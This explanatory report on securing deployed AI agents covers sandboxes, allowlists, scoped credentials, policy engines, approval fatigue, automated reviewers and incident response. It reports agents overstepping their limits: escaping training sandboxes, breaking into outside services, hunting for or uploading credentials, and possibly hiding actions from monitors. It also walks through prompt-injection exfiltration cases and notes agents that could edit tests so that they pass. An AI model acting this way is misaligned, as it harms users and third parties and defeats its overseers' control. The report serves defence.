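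This is a problem for a firm that treats everything its employees type as trusted when it applies the trifecta. Employees frequently paste text from emails, websites and colleagues, often without reading it closely. Unless the firm can rule this out, it should assume that any agent with a text box processes untrusted content.

Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment work in this situation. An egress rule would have blocked the transfer, whatever the user seemed to want, and a file restriction would have stopped the agent from reading the credentials. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read stored keys unless somebody adds a restriction, so it relies mainly on its network rule to stop those keys from being sent out. A company with sensitive credentials on developers' machines would be safer with both controls.

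Anthropic's staff created another risk when they discussed the exercise and shared the working prompt on Slack, the internal chat service, which some of the company's agents read. After somebody pointed this out, the staff added a distinctive marker to the discussion so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt. Security teams can avoid this risk by keeping such material where agents can't access it.

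### The leak through an approved domain

In another case, the data went to a destination that Anthropic had approved. Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that can send data only to destinations on an allowlist. The list has to include Anthropic's *API*, through which programs use Claude, because Cowork can't work without it. Somebody outside the company reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could lead Claude to upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the files through because the destination was on the allowlist.

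The virtual machine was not breached and the proxy applied its rule correctly, but a stranger could obtain any file in the shared folder. Anthropic had allowed access to its own API, which also allowed uploads to any account on it. Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now describes each entry as a "capability grant", because allowing a domain allows every function the agent can reach there.

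An allowlist entry meant for downloads can also let data out. A company might permit a file-sharing site so that its agent can download suppliers' catalogues. Unless the company adds further rules, the agent can probably upload files there too, including to an account the company doesn't control. Allowing the agent to download code from a public hosting service may also let it publish code there. For each entry, a company should ask what the agent could send, whose account could receive it, and whether the service could pass it on.

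Package services are another common exception. When OpenAI disabled internet access for some training and testing tasks, it still gave models access to Artifactory, a third-party product that supplies software packages. OpenAI described this in its account of the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A company that allows this has to secure the package service as carefully as the sandbox, because the agent's code can send requests to both.

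Anthropic fixed Cowork's leak by checking which session a request belongs to. Each virtual machine receives its own *session token*, a temporary credential that identifies it. A proxy inside the virtual machine now lets requests through to Anthropic's API only if they carry that token. It therefore rejects uploads that use an attacker's credentials, even though the destination is still on the allowlist. It also blocks a type of request that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere.

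Anthropic put this check inside the virtual machine because its servers can't tell Cowork's requests apart from any other customer's. The disadvantage is that the proxy is closer to the code it restricts, so the company must make sure the agent can't gain the rights to alter the proxy.

Deployers can sometimes apply the same idea to services they rent. Some large cloud providers let a company block traffic from its network to accounts other than its own. An agent could then save files to the company's storage but not to someone else's at the same provider. If a service offers no such restriction, the company could block uploads to it or keep sensitive data away from agents that use it.

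### Email, shared documents and connected services

The office agent can leak the customer list by email without making a forbidden connection. It connects only to the firm's own mail server, which the allowlist has to include, and the mail server then delivers the message to any address. An egress rule on the sandbox can't prevent this, because the traffic that leaves the firm's network comes from the mail server.

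Data can also leave through shared documents and other office services. The agent might copy private prices into a planning document that a supplier can open, attach a customer's record to a calendar invitation, or post the record in a chat channel that includes outside guests. Such leaks can easily happen by accident in documents that many people share online.

Connectors that run on another company's servers are even harder to control. The sandbox's rules govern the request to the connector, but not what the connector does with the data afterwards. Anthropic notes that a company can inspect a locally installed tool and keep it at a fixed version, whereas the operator of a remote tool can change how the tool behaves after the company has approved it. Anthropic continually reviews the connectors in its own directory. It advises companies to treat any others as untrusted and to try them on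 fake data first.

Logs may not reveal these leaks. Anthropic says that when an injected instruction leads an agent to send data through a permitted tool, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect tool output before the agent reads it, and has found that a small, fast model can do this. The checks add delay and miss some attacks, but they give the company a chance to act before the data leaves.

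Limits are more reliable when the service that sends or shares the data enforces them. The firm can keep an allowlist of recipients on its mail server and bar the agent's account from sharing documents outside the company. SC Media also recommends "sealed" tools, in which the agent chooses a tool and fills in a few values, and a separate program makes the network request. Each tool has its own allowlist, so a parcel-tracking tool could contact only the courier. SC Media found no single project that supplies all of this, so most firms would have to assemble it themselves.

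A sealed tool with a free-text field can still let private data out. The office agent's replies have to contain some free text, and a permitted reply to one customer might include another customer's address. No rule about where replies can go can prevent that, so the firm also has to limit which records the agent can read while it writes.

### Training without the live internet

OpenAI now applies the strictest rule, no live internet access, when it trains its most advanced models. It restarted training under the new rules on 1 October 2026 and explained the change on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. A November follow-up, *Managing frontier AI risk*, justifies the rule by the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. During training, OpenAI is less certain of a model's alignment, so it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring.

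Network and cloud perimeters cut the whole computing cluster off from the internet, and sandboxes and virtual machines isolate the work inside it. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents can still use browsers, coding environments and tools for operating a computer, but only inside this closed environment. They can communicate only with agents OpenAI has authorised them to contact.

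OpenAI had to replace the parts of the internet that training requires. Its models power agents that browse websites and use apps for customers, so they need to practise those tasks. The company built what it calls an "offline world", a large collection of indexed and cached web pages. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* reports that it also uses simulated internet environments. A model can learn to search and follow links there without affecting real websites.

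Even this environment needs supporting services. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, OpenAI kept some connections for metrics, logging and authentication after the Hugging Face incident, and its own tests found weaknesses in almost all of them. The model can also reach the page cache. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, advise developers to run test attacks on every service that a model could reach during training, including the cache.

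In August 2026, OpenAI said that securing its research environments had brought "great cost and delays". It had paused research-cluster work that let models run code or use tools with internet access, restored a limited path for running code, and then reviewed each type of work separately. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer cited in UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* said that training runs need many resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers constantly create and change the environments. Any such change could open a new way out of an environment.

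Physically disconnecting the data centres from the internet would cost even more. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said research teams would have to work at the data centres. He doubted that the extra security would justify the expense. OpenAI describes network and cloud barriers, which presumably let its researchers keep working from elsewhere. The New Indian Express reports that Anthropic has also begun to restrict internet access for its newest models.

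Most deployers can't copy this, because their agents do live work. A model that is learning to browse can practise on an old copy of a courier's website, but an agent that tells customers where their parcels are needs current data and has to send its replies outside the company. OpenAI doesn't keep its own models offline after training either. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that employees can give models in internal use access to the wider internet, Slack, code and internal systems. At that stage, OpenAI relies more on alignment, system-level controls and live monitoring.

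Some deployers can partly limit what leaves through web search. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a setting that lets ChatGPT search OpenAI's indexed and cached pages instead of the live web. Because a cached search doesn't contact the website, it can't carry private data to the site's owner. The cached page may still contain hostile instructions, so the agent also needs limits on its other ways of sending data. The setting suits general research, but OpenAI doesn't recommend it for work that needs current information, a particular web address or evidence fit for an audit. If the cache lacks a page, the user can upload the material or, where the company permits it, use live search.

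Tasks that use only the firm's own files are much easier to keep offline. To make the sales manager's chart, the agent needs the twelve spreadsheets and charting software. If the firm installs the software in advance, the agent can do the job without network access.

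## Limiting identities, permissions and actions

Suppose the office firm gives its agent a refund tool and a valid key to the firm's account at a payment company. It also runs the agent in a sandbox that no code can escape and whose only outside connection is to the payment company. A customer complains about a £40 order, and the agent refunds £4,000. The payment company checks that the key is valid and pays. The firm loses £3,960 even though the sandbox worked as designed.

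Isolation limits which systems the agent can reach, but once the agent can reach the payment company, the firm also needs to limit what the agent does there. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells such controls. AWS advises companies to treat the model as untrusted and to put the controls in the software that runs the model's tool calls.

Ziv Karliner, who runs Pillar Security, gives a similar example in SC Media. An agent that reconciles invoices may need to read financial records and propose corrections, but it should need separate authorisation to change a supplier's bank details or issue a payment, even if it concludes that doing so would resolve a discrepancy. Karliner wants the tools, credentials and access controls to enforce this requirement, because an instruction in the prompt can't enforce it.

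### Whose permissions the agent uses

An agent can inherit an employee's access or have its own identity. Running an agent under a salesman's login saves the firm from managing a new account, but gives the agent more access than its task needs. The records also show the salesman's name whether he or the agent acted, and cancelling the login to stop the agent locks him out too.

If the agent has its own identity, administrators can limit it to the sales mailbox and the refund tool and can tell its actions apart from the salesman's. The disadvantage is that a shared agent may do things for an employee that the employee is not allowed to do, which is known as the confused deputy problem.

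AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, wrote that an agent working for an employee should have no more permissions than that employee, according to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026). He expects many jobs to need fewer permissions. A firm can follow this advice by giving the agent its own identity and allowing only what both the agent and the employee may do. If the agent may refund up to £500 and a junior employee up to £100, the limit is £100 when the junior employee asks and £500 when a manager with a £2,000 limit asks.

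Anthropic thinks the eventual answer may be to combine the agent's own permissions with those of the employee making the request. For a shared agent, this seems clearly better than using either alone. But when a customer's email arrives and no employee has asked for anything, only the agent's own permissions apply, so the firm should limit these further for such requests.

Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at Forrester, told Observer that large companies will have agents running across several clouds and business applications, each with separate controls, and that the industry has not fully solved how to govern them together. An administrator who cancels an agent's identity in one system may leave it active in another.

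### Keys that expire and secrets the agent never sees

An agent's key to a payment system should be narrow, short-lived and separately revocable. A narrow key might allow refunds on existing orders but no changes to bank details. If the key expires after 15 minutes, a thief who copies it has at most 15 minutes to use it. If it belongs to one agent session, the firm can cancel it without interrupting other work. Anthropic's session tokens in Claude Cowork also have reduced permissions, and the company can revoke them without revoking the user's credentials.

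Expiry alone is a weak limit because agents work quickly. An agent that issues one £500 refund a second could pay out £450,000 in 15 minutes.

Agents also pick up credentials that nobody meant them to use, which can be dangerous even without prompt injection. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that began searching settings and configuration files for other tokens after a login error partway through a task. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic attributes such incidents to overeager behaviour, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user would approve.

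An agent can use a secret key without seeing it. The firm keeps the real key in a gateway outside the sandbox and gives the agent a placeholder, which the gateway replaces with the key when the agent sends a request to, for example, a payment company. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, Claude would have had no working cloud credentials to send out if the employee's machine had held only placeholders. Hiding the key prevents theft but not misuse, because the gateway adds the key to a request for a £4,000 refund just as it does for a £40 one.

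### One refund, from request to log

In December 2025, Amazon added a policy engine to AgentCore, its service for running agents. Administrators write the rules in a policy language called Cedar, or describe them in ordinary English for software to convert. In the example from AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, only a user named John may process refunds, up to a limit of $500. Suppose John's agent tries to refund $750, the amount in one of AWS's test requests:

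1. The model returns text that names the refund tool and gives an order number, the amount and a reason, "Defective product".
2. The agent loop sends this request to a gateway, with proof of John's identity.
3. The policy engine checks who is asking, which action they want, which system it affects and whether the rule's conditions hold.
4. No rule permits a $750 refund, so the engine refuses. It would also refuse if one rule permitted the refund and another forbade it.
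5. The gateway records the decision and returns the refusal to the agent loop. The payment company never receives the request.

A useful log entry would contain something like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 14:32:07 |
| Agent and session | Office agent, session 118 |
| Acting for | John |
| Requested action | Refund $750 on order 12346 |
| Reason given by the model | Defective product |
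| Decision | Refused: no rule permits this amount |

The model supplies the reason for the refund, and that reason may be false. The engine doesn't use it, so a persuasive explanation can't raise the limit. But the engine also can't check whether the product was defective, so it would permit a $400 refund for one that worked.

In AWS's example, the description sets the limit at "$500 or less", but the rule permits only amounts below 500, so John can't refund exactly $500. At worst, this mistake leads to a complaint. The opposite mistake would allow refunds above the intended limit, and the engine would apply it just as consistently, so companies should test their rules, especially at the limits.

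At its 2026 conference, AWS announced a preview of Greenlight, a service for setting rules on what AI agents can do. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), a language model drafts the rules from a company's documents and past tool calls. Greenlight then uses mathematical logic to find conflicts and unintended routes to resources, and shows which recorded calls a proposed rule would have blocked.

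According to ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*, Garman justified the service by arguing that an agent that makes an error in 0.1% of steps has only about a 35% chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly. (The chance is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or nearly 37%, if errors are independent and any one of them ruins the job.) He also claimed that the logic proves an agent cannot break a specified rule. Such a proof covers the rule as written, but it can't show that the limit should have been $50 or that a permitted refund is the right one.

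### Rules on sequences of actions

An agent that can't refund $750 could issue two refunds of $375. Cedar would permit both, because it evaluates each request separately. In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, a policy language that extends Cedar with conditions on what the agent has already done. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), a rule can depend on whether something happened within a set period, how often it happened, how many different values it involved, or a running total. The firm could cap total refunds on any one order at $500 a month.

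A rule can also require approval before an action. In an example from AWS's *Temporal policies*, an agent may sell shares only if it received approval within the previous hour. The approval must name the same stock and number of shares, so an agent can't use approval for 100 shares to sell 10,000.

A limit based on a running total can fail when an agent makes several requests at once. Suppose a rule caps total transfers at $5,000, and three requests for $2,000 each arrive before any payment finishes. If the rule counts completed transfers, the total is still zero at each request, so the engine permits all three and $6,000 leaves. If the rule counts requested transfers, the third request would bring the total to $6,000, so the engine refuses it. The two versions of the rule differ by a single word, according to InfoQ.

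The firm might forbid the office agent from sending any outside message after it has read customer data. Applied strictly, this rule would stop the agent from doing its job, since it has to look up an order before replying about it. The firm could instead block outside messages for the rest of the session, except to the customer whose record the agent has read. The next session would have to start without the old data, or the restriction would be easy to evade.

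Sequence rules depend on an accurate history. The company has to authenticate each event, be able to trust the timestamps, and store the records securely, because they may contain sensitive data. Checks can take longer as the history grows. When Dogwood came out, Cedar's tools for mathematically analysing a set of rules did not work on sequence conditions, so companies could prove less about rules that used them.

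### Strands Box as a worked system

Strands Box, which AWS released in October 2026, combines a sandbox with Dogwood rules. It is an open-source developer preview that runs only on Macs with Apple's own chips, though AWS plans a Linux version. According to Help Net Security's *Strands Box*, it puts the agent in an operating-system sandbox, using Apple's Seatbelt, and sends the agent's actions through four checkpoints. These handle shell commands (typed text that controls the computer), Python code, connectors to other software, and network traffic, respectively.

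Each of the four checkpoints submits actions to a Dogwood engine on the same machine, which blocks any action that no rule permits. The checkpoints all add to one shared history, so a single rule can connect events that would remain unconnected in separate histories. For example, if a Python program reads a file in the customer-data folder and a shell command later tries to contact a website, a rule can block the request because of the earlier read.

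The rules can also limit ordinary work. In AWS's demonstration, an agent may post to a chat service three times in ten minutes. A fourth post within that time fails with an error that names the rule, so the agent can wait instead of trying other ways to post. Marc Brooker, the AWS engineer who wrote about the design, also suggests capping a payment service at $100 a day, or letting an agent publish code only after its tests pass. The payment cap is harder to get around, because an agent that can edit the tests may be able to make them pass without fixing the code.

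The network gateway replaces the agent's placeholder keys with the real ones, so an agent that prints all its settings reveals nothing useful about the real keys.

AWS acknowledges several limits. When a user gives the agent direct access to a folder, the operating system controls that access, and the policy engine has no record of what the agent reads there. If the customer-data folder is on the direct-access list, the rule against later web requests never takes effect. For the rule to work, the user has to leave the folder off the list and make the agent read it through a checkpoint. A user can easily list the folder by mistake, and the mistake is hard to notice because everything else keeps working.

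Strands Box also relies on more code than a plain sandbox does, including its own interpreters for shell commands and Python. Brooker warns that a bug in this code could let an agent bypass the rules, and Anthropic's experience with its own custom-built parts suggests taking that warning seriously. Brooker also concedes that Dogwood rules can look hard to read and write, but says that advanced coding agents already write them well. If a company uses an agent to draft the rules, someone who understands them should check them before they take effect.

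### Separating the plan from untrusted data

The policy engine that refused John's $750 refund can't distinguish a permitted refund that the employee requested from one prompted by a hostile email. Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (2026) describes how Google addresses this by having a language model compare each proposed action with the user's request and with company rules written in plain language. In Google's example, an agent reads a document with hidden text telling it to delete some drafts, and the model blocks the deletion because the user did not ask for it. This covers cases that nobody wrote a fixed rule for, but Google warns that the model's verdicts may vary and recommends using other controls alongside it.

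*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a design that keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. That model receives only the trusted user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads untrusted text and extracts values from it, but cannot call tools. A custom interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks each tool call against the rules before running it.

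Suppose an employee asks the agent to read a customer's latest email and refund the order it mentions. The first model writes a plan to fetch the email, extract the order number, look up the price and issue the refund. The second model then reads the email. If the email also contains an instruction to send out the customer list, the second model may treat it as legitimate, but it cannot add that step to the plan.

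The email can still change the values in the plan. For example, it might give the number of somebody else's more expensive order. Because the interpreter tracks that the number came from an email, a rule can require that the order belong to the sender or that a person approve the refund. Tracking each value also allows finer rules than a history of events does. Dogwood's history shows that an agent read customer data before it wrote a message, whereas CaMeL's tracking can show whether any of that data went into the message.

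On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. The design suits tasks whose steps the first model can plan in advance, but works much less well for a request such as "do whatever this email asks", because the steps depend on the untrusted text. Somebody also has to write the rules, and frequent requests for approval could tire users. The published code is a research prototype, so a company using it would have to harden and maintain it.

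### Approval and its error rates

Companies often rely on a person to approve whatever the other controls can't settle. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and it reported 97% in August 2026. A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 99% of them were safe.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that provides better evidence. A research company gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and, partway through, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer, but the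 decline within a session is still strong evidence of approval fatigue.

Permission prompts fell by 84% after Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, so a developer who used to get 100 prompts would now get 16. Developers can give each remaining prompt more attention, but the figure doesn't show how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped.

Anthropic also uses a language model to approve or block actions in Claude Code's auto mode. The model receives the user's messages and the proposed tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to approve a bad action, or tool results, which may contain hostile instructions. A quick check flags doubtful actions, and a slower check reconsiders them.

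The reviewer blocked 0.4% of harmless actions across 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The quick check alone missed 6.6% but blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, so Anthropic accepted more misses in return for far fewer interruptions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

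Other tests produced very different miss rates:

| Dangerous actions tested | Share the reviewer missed |
|---|---|
| 52 overeager actions from Anthropic staff's sessions | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| The 1,053 dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers | 11% |
| Attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, after Anthropic's fixes | 7% |
| 142 unauthorised actions in a stress test with ambiguous tasks | 81% |

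Anthropic itself reported the first four rates. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises the stress test, which placed permitted and forbidden targets close together. Some of the test's actions skipped the reviewer because Claude Code allows edits inside a project without review. Among the actions that were reviewed, the miss rate was still 70%. A company can't assume that any of these rates will apply to it, because the result depends heavily on how clear its instructions are.

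To illustrate the rates of 0.4% and 17%, suppose that 1% of 10,000 commands are risky. The 1% is invented, and the real share could be much lower.

| | Risky | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All commands | 100 | 9,900 |
| Blocked | 83 | about 40 |
| Allowed | 17 | about 9,860 |

About two-thirds of the automatic reviewer's blocks are justified. If only 0.1% of commands were risky, it would still block about 40 harmless ones but only about 8 risky ones, so most blocks would be false alarms. On these figures, the reviewer is much better than a tired person, though it still lets 17 of every 100 risky commands run. People who caught risky commands at the paid testers' rate would let about 86 through.

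The damage from those 17 depends on the agent's permissions. If each is a wrong refund and the policy engine caps each refund at £500, the firm loses at most £8,500. If the agent has an unrestricted key, one of them could empty the account.

### Which actions still need a person

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Karliner's list of actions that need extra authorisation includes payments, changes to permissions and transfers of sensitive data. A firm can draw up its own list by asking whether it can undo the action, how much it could cost, and whether it affects anyone outside the firm. For the office agent, the answers might look like this:

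| Action | Can the firm undo it? | Likely cost of a mistake | Effect on outsiders | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply | Yes | A little staff time | None | Agent |
| Send a delivery date to the address on file | No | Small | One customer may wait in for a parcel | Agent, using a template |
| Refund £30 | Not reliably | £30 | One customer | Agent, within a daily total |
| Refund £750 | Not reliably | £750 | One customer | Employee |
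| Delete a customer's account | Only from a backup | Lost orders | The customer loses access | Employee |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Yes, until the next payment | A whole invoice | The supplier goes unpaid | Employee, after phoning the supplier |
| Send the customer list outside the firm | No | Potentially very large | Every customer | Nobody: the policy engine refuses |

An action shouldn't be exempt from approval just because its value is low, since an agent can repeat it thousands of times. The £30 refund is safe to automate only because there is a daily limit on the total refunded. An action that the firm can undo may also need approval if outsiders will rely on it before anyone notices a mistake.

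Only a few actions should need a person's approval. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that people look harder at a few substantial decisions than at a stream of small ones. For a refund, the approval screen should show the actual amount and recipient instead of the agent's summary, and the approval should cover only that refund and expire soon afterwards. The firm can check whether its employees are still paying attention by occasionally inserting a plainly wrong refund that the system will never pay and counting how many people approve it.

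## Detecting a breach and stopping the system

Preventive limits sometimes fail, as the leak through Cowork's allowlist showed. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. Companies therefore also need to notice when a limit fails, stop the system and repair the damage.

### The stages of a response

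Suppose that at 14:00 a hostile email leads the office agent to start refunding £30 on one order after another, although none of the customers has complained. The firm's response might go like this:

1. *Record.* The gateway outside the sandbox logs every refund request, with the time, the session and the order.
2. *Alert.* At 14:02, a program that counts refunds alerts the employee on duty.
3. *Review.* The employee looks for an innocent explanation, such as a product recall, and finds none.
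4. *Stop.* At 14:12 she orders a stop, and the last refund goes out a minute later.
5. *Revoke credentials.* An administrator cancels the agent's payment key and mailbox login, in case a copy of either exists elsewhere.
6. *Preserve evidence.* The administrator saves the log, the email and a copy of the sandbox.
7. *Restore.* The firm recovers what money it can, fixes the weakness, tests the agent and restarts it with less access.
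8. *Notify.* The firm tells the payment company, the affected customers and any authority that the law requires it to inform.

These stages often overlap. Cancelling the payment key may be the quickest way to stop the refunds, and customers may need a warning long before the agent restarts.

The later stages depend on the records, so the agent must not be able to change them. The gateway can send each entry to a separate system where the agent's credentials don't work and the gateway can add entries but not edit them. For more protection, each entry can include a *hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from that entry and the previous hash. If somebody alters an entry, its recalculated hash no longer matches the one used in the next entry. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so the firm should regularly copy the latest one to a place the intruder can't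 reach.

Hashes reveal altered log entries, but not actions that were never logged. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found a weakness at OpenAI that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes. The office firm can look for missing entries by comparing its log with the payment company's list of refunds.

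Somebody also has to read the records. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, called keeping close tabs on agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring" in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Employees may notice problems that software misses. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) says that OpenAI has introduced a new internal process for reporting safety issues.

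Evidence is easy to lose because many sandboxes are temporary. NVIDIA recommends using a new sandbox for each task, which is good protection, but automatically deleting the old ones also removes the files and programs that an investigator needs. An order to stop the system should therefore also suspend deletion. The preserved sandbox may contain passwords and customers' data, so the firm has to restrict who can open it.

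Notification can take much longer than the other stages. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking for information about public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal, including some private files. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. The warning came 84 days after the breach and 30 days after OpenAI discovered it. Australian authorities said the agent had not accessed any individual's personal data. If it had copied passwords, the portal's operators would have had no reason to change them until the warning. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, The Tribune reports.

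### The exposure window

The *exposure window* is the time during which a misbehaving system can keep acting:

exposure window = detection time + decision time + stopping time

Detection time runs from the first harmful action to the alert, decision time from the alert to the order to stop, and stopping time from the order to the last action. Multiplying the window by the rate of actions gives the number of harmful actions. If the office agent issues six wrong refunds a minute for 2 + 10 + 1 = 13 minutes, it issues 78 of them, worth £2,340. Delays at different points change the result:

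| Situation | Detection | Decision | Stopping | Wrong refunds | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alert and decision | 2 min | 10 min | 1 min | 78 | £2,340 |
| Nobody knows who may stop the agent | 2 min | 2 hours | 1 min | 738 | £22,140 |
| No alert, and an accountant finds the refunds the next morning | 16 hours | 10 min | 1 min | 5,826 | £174,780 |

Cutting the stopping time from a minute to a second would save less than £180 in each case. A firm should first shorten the longest part of the window, which for many firms is probably detection.

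A preventive limit can work faster than any of these responses. If the policy engine capped refunds at £1,000 a day, it would refuse the 34th refund, less than six minutes after the first. Monitoring is most useful for harm that no such limit covers.

The calculation assumes that each action does about the same harm. An agent that emails the whole customer list to a stranger does nearly all the damage with its first action. Any alert would come too late, so the firm has to prevent that action. The rate also has to include every copy of the agent. Ten copies working at the same speed do as much in 13 minutes as one does in over two hours.

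### The incident of 20 September 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI detected a breach quickly but took much longer to stop it. The response times are the company's own figures.

An OpenAI agent in training was trying to identify the author of a blog post from clues. It should have had no internet access, but a gap in the network restrictions let it send queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, Business Today reports. The run should have stopped automatically, but it didn't. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying that this led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours later.

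Detection took up only about a tenth of the exposure window. Most of the rest was spent deciding whether to stop the run and then stopping it. A person who sees a run continue after an alert needs to know whether the run was cleared as safe or an automatic stop failed. Displaying the result of each automatic stop would help, as would naming one person who can order a stop without asking anyone else.

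OpenAI already had a rule that should limit such delays. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, the company expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the September alert was one of these, staff missed the deadline by more than an hour and a half. The rule is still a good one because it makes stopping the default when staff can't decide.

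The 15-minute alert may not be typical. Mediafax reports that OpenAI later found other cases in which agents had reached outside services through the same part of its network, and that its monitoring had rated some of them less severely than expected. Some assessments had counted an attempt as a failure because the agent didn't get the information it was looking for, even though its requests had left the sandbox. A company should rate an alert by the boundary the agent crossed, whether or not the agent succeeded at its task.

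Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the research firm Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not responded to questions about this.

The company paused training and other tool-using work with its most capable models, its second such pause in three months. It said it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more red-team testing. According to Mediafax, it added two independent blocks, either of which should prevent the same kind of access, and decided to start a new training run rather than continue with the model involved.

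During the pause, OpenAI's red-team agents found further weaknesses that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired these, judged for itself that the system was ready, and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. Fixing only the original gap would have left these weaknesses in place, which is a good reason to test the whole environment before a restart.

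NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, a syndicated story, dates the incident to 2 September. Kahn, who wrote the day after OpenAI published its technical report, gives 20 September, and so does IT之家 in its account of OpenAI's November post. The later date also fits the pause, since 20 September is 11 days before 1 October. The syndicated story probably left the zero off "20".

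### What a stop has to cover

Stopping the model prevents it from choosing new actions, but actions it has already started or arranged can continue. For the office agent, a complete stop has to cover at least these:

| What may remain active | What could still happen | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|
| Running programs | A script the agent wrote keeps issuing refunds | End every process the agent started |
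| Scheduled jobs | A weekly task starts the agent again on Monday | Disable the agent's jobs in every scheduler |
| Copies | Other sessions or helper agents continue the work | Stop everything that belongs to the same job |
| Queued actions | Emails and refunds that are waiting go out | Hold the queue and check each item |
| Live tokens | A copied key still works from another machine | Revoke the keys and close any sessions opened with them |

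The stopping time ends only when the last of these has stopped. Some services accept a token until it expires without checking whether anyone has cancelled it. If such a token lasts 15 minutes, it can add up to 15 minutes to the exposure window, even if the model stops at once.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that each job receives an identifier, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room before producing output for that job. Once someone orders a stop, Control Room refuses the job's further requests. OpenAI says output stops within 35 seconds. The delay arises because the software briefly stores earlier permissions to cope with the number of requests. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about relying on remembered checks for this reason. OpenAI says it is working to reduce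 the delay to zero.

OpenAI put the shutdown control in the software that runs the models because its research code is decentralised and changes often. The control therefore works even if a job's code doesn't respond to a shutdown instruction, and it covers all the models working under the same identifier. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the surrounding process may keep running after it loses access to the model. A program the model has already written might then continue, so the company still needs a way to end processes and close network connections.

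The 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives the order. If Control Room had existed in September and staff had ordered a stop 30 minutes after the alert, the window would have been about 46 minutes, less than a third of the actual one. Detection and decision would still have taken almost all of that time.

Automatic orders can remove most of the decision time. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI now stops work automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. This makes sense for training, where no job should have live internet access. The office firm has a harder choice when refunds suddenly rise, because the cause could be an attack or a faulty batch of kettles. It could automatically hold further refunds and let an employee decide whether to stop the agent completely.

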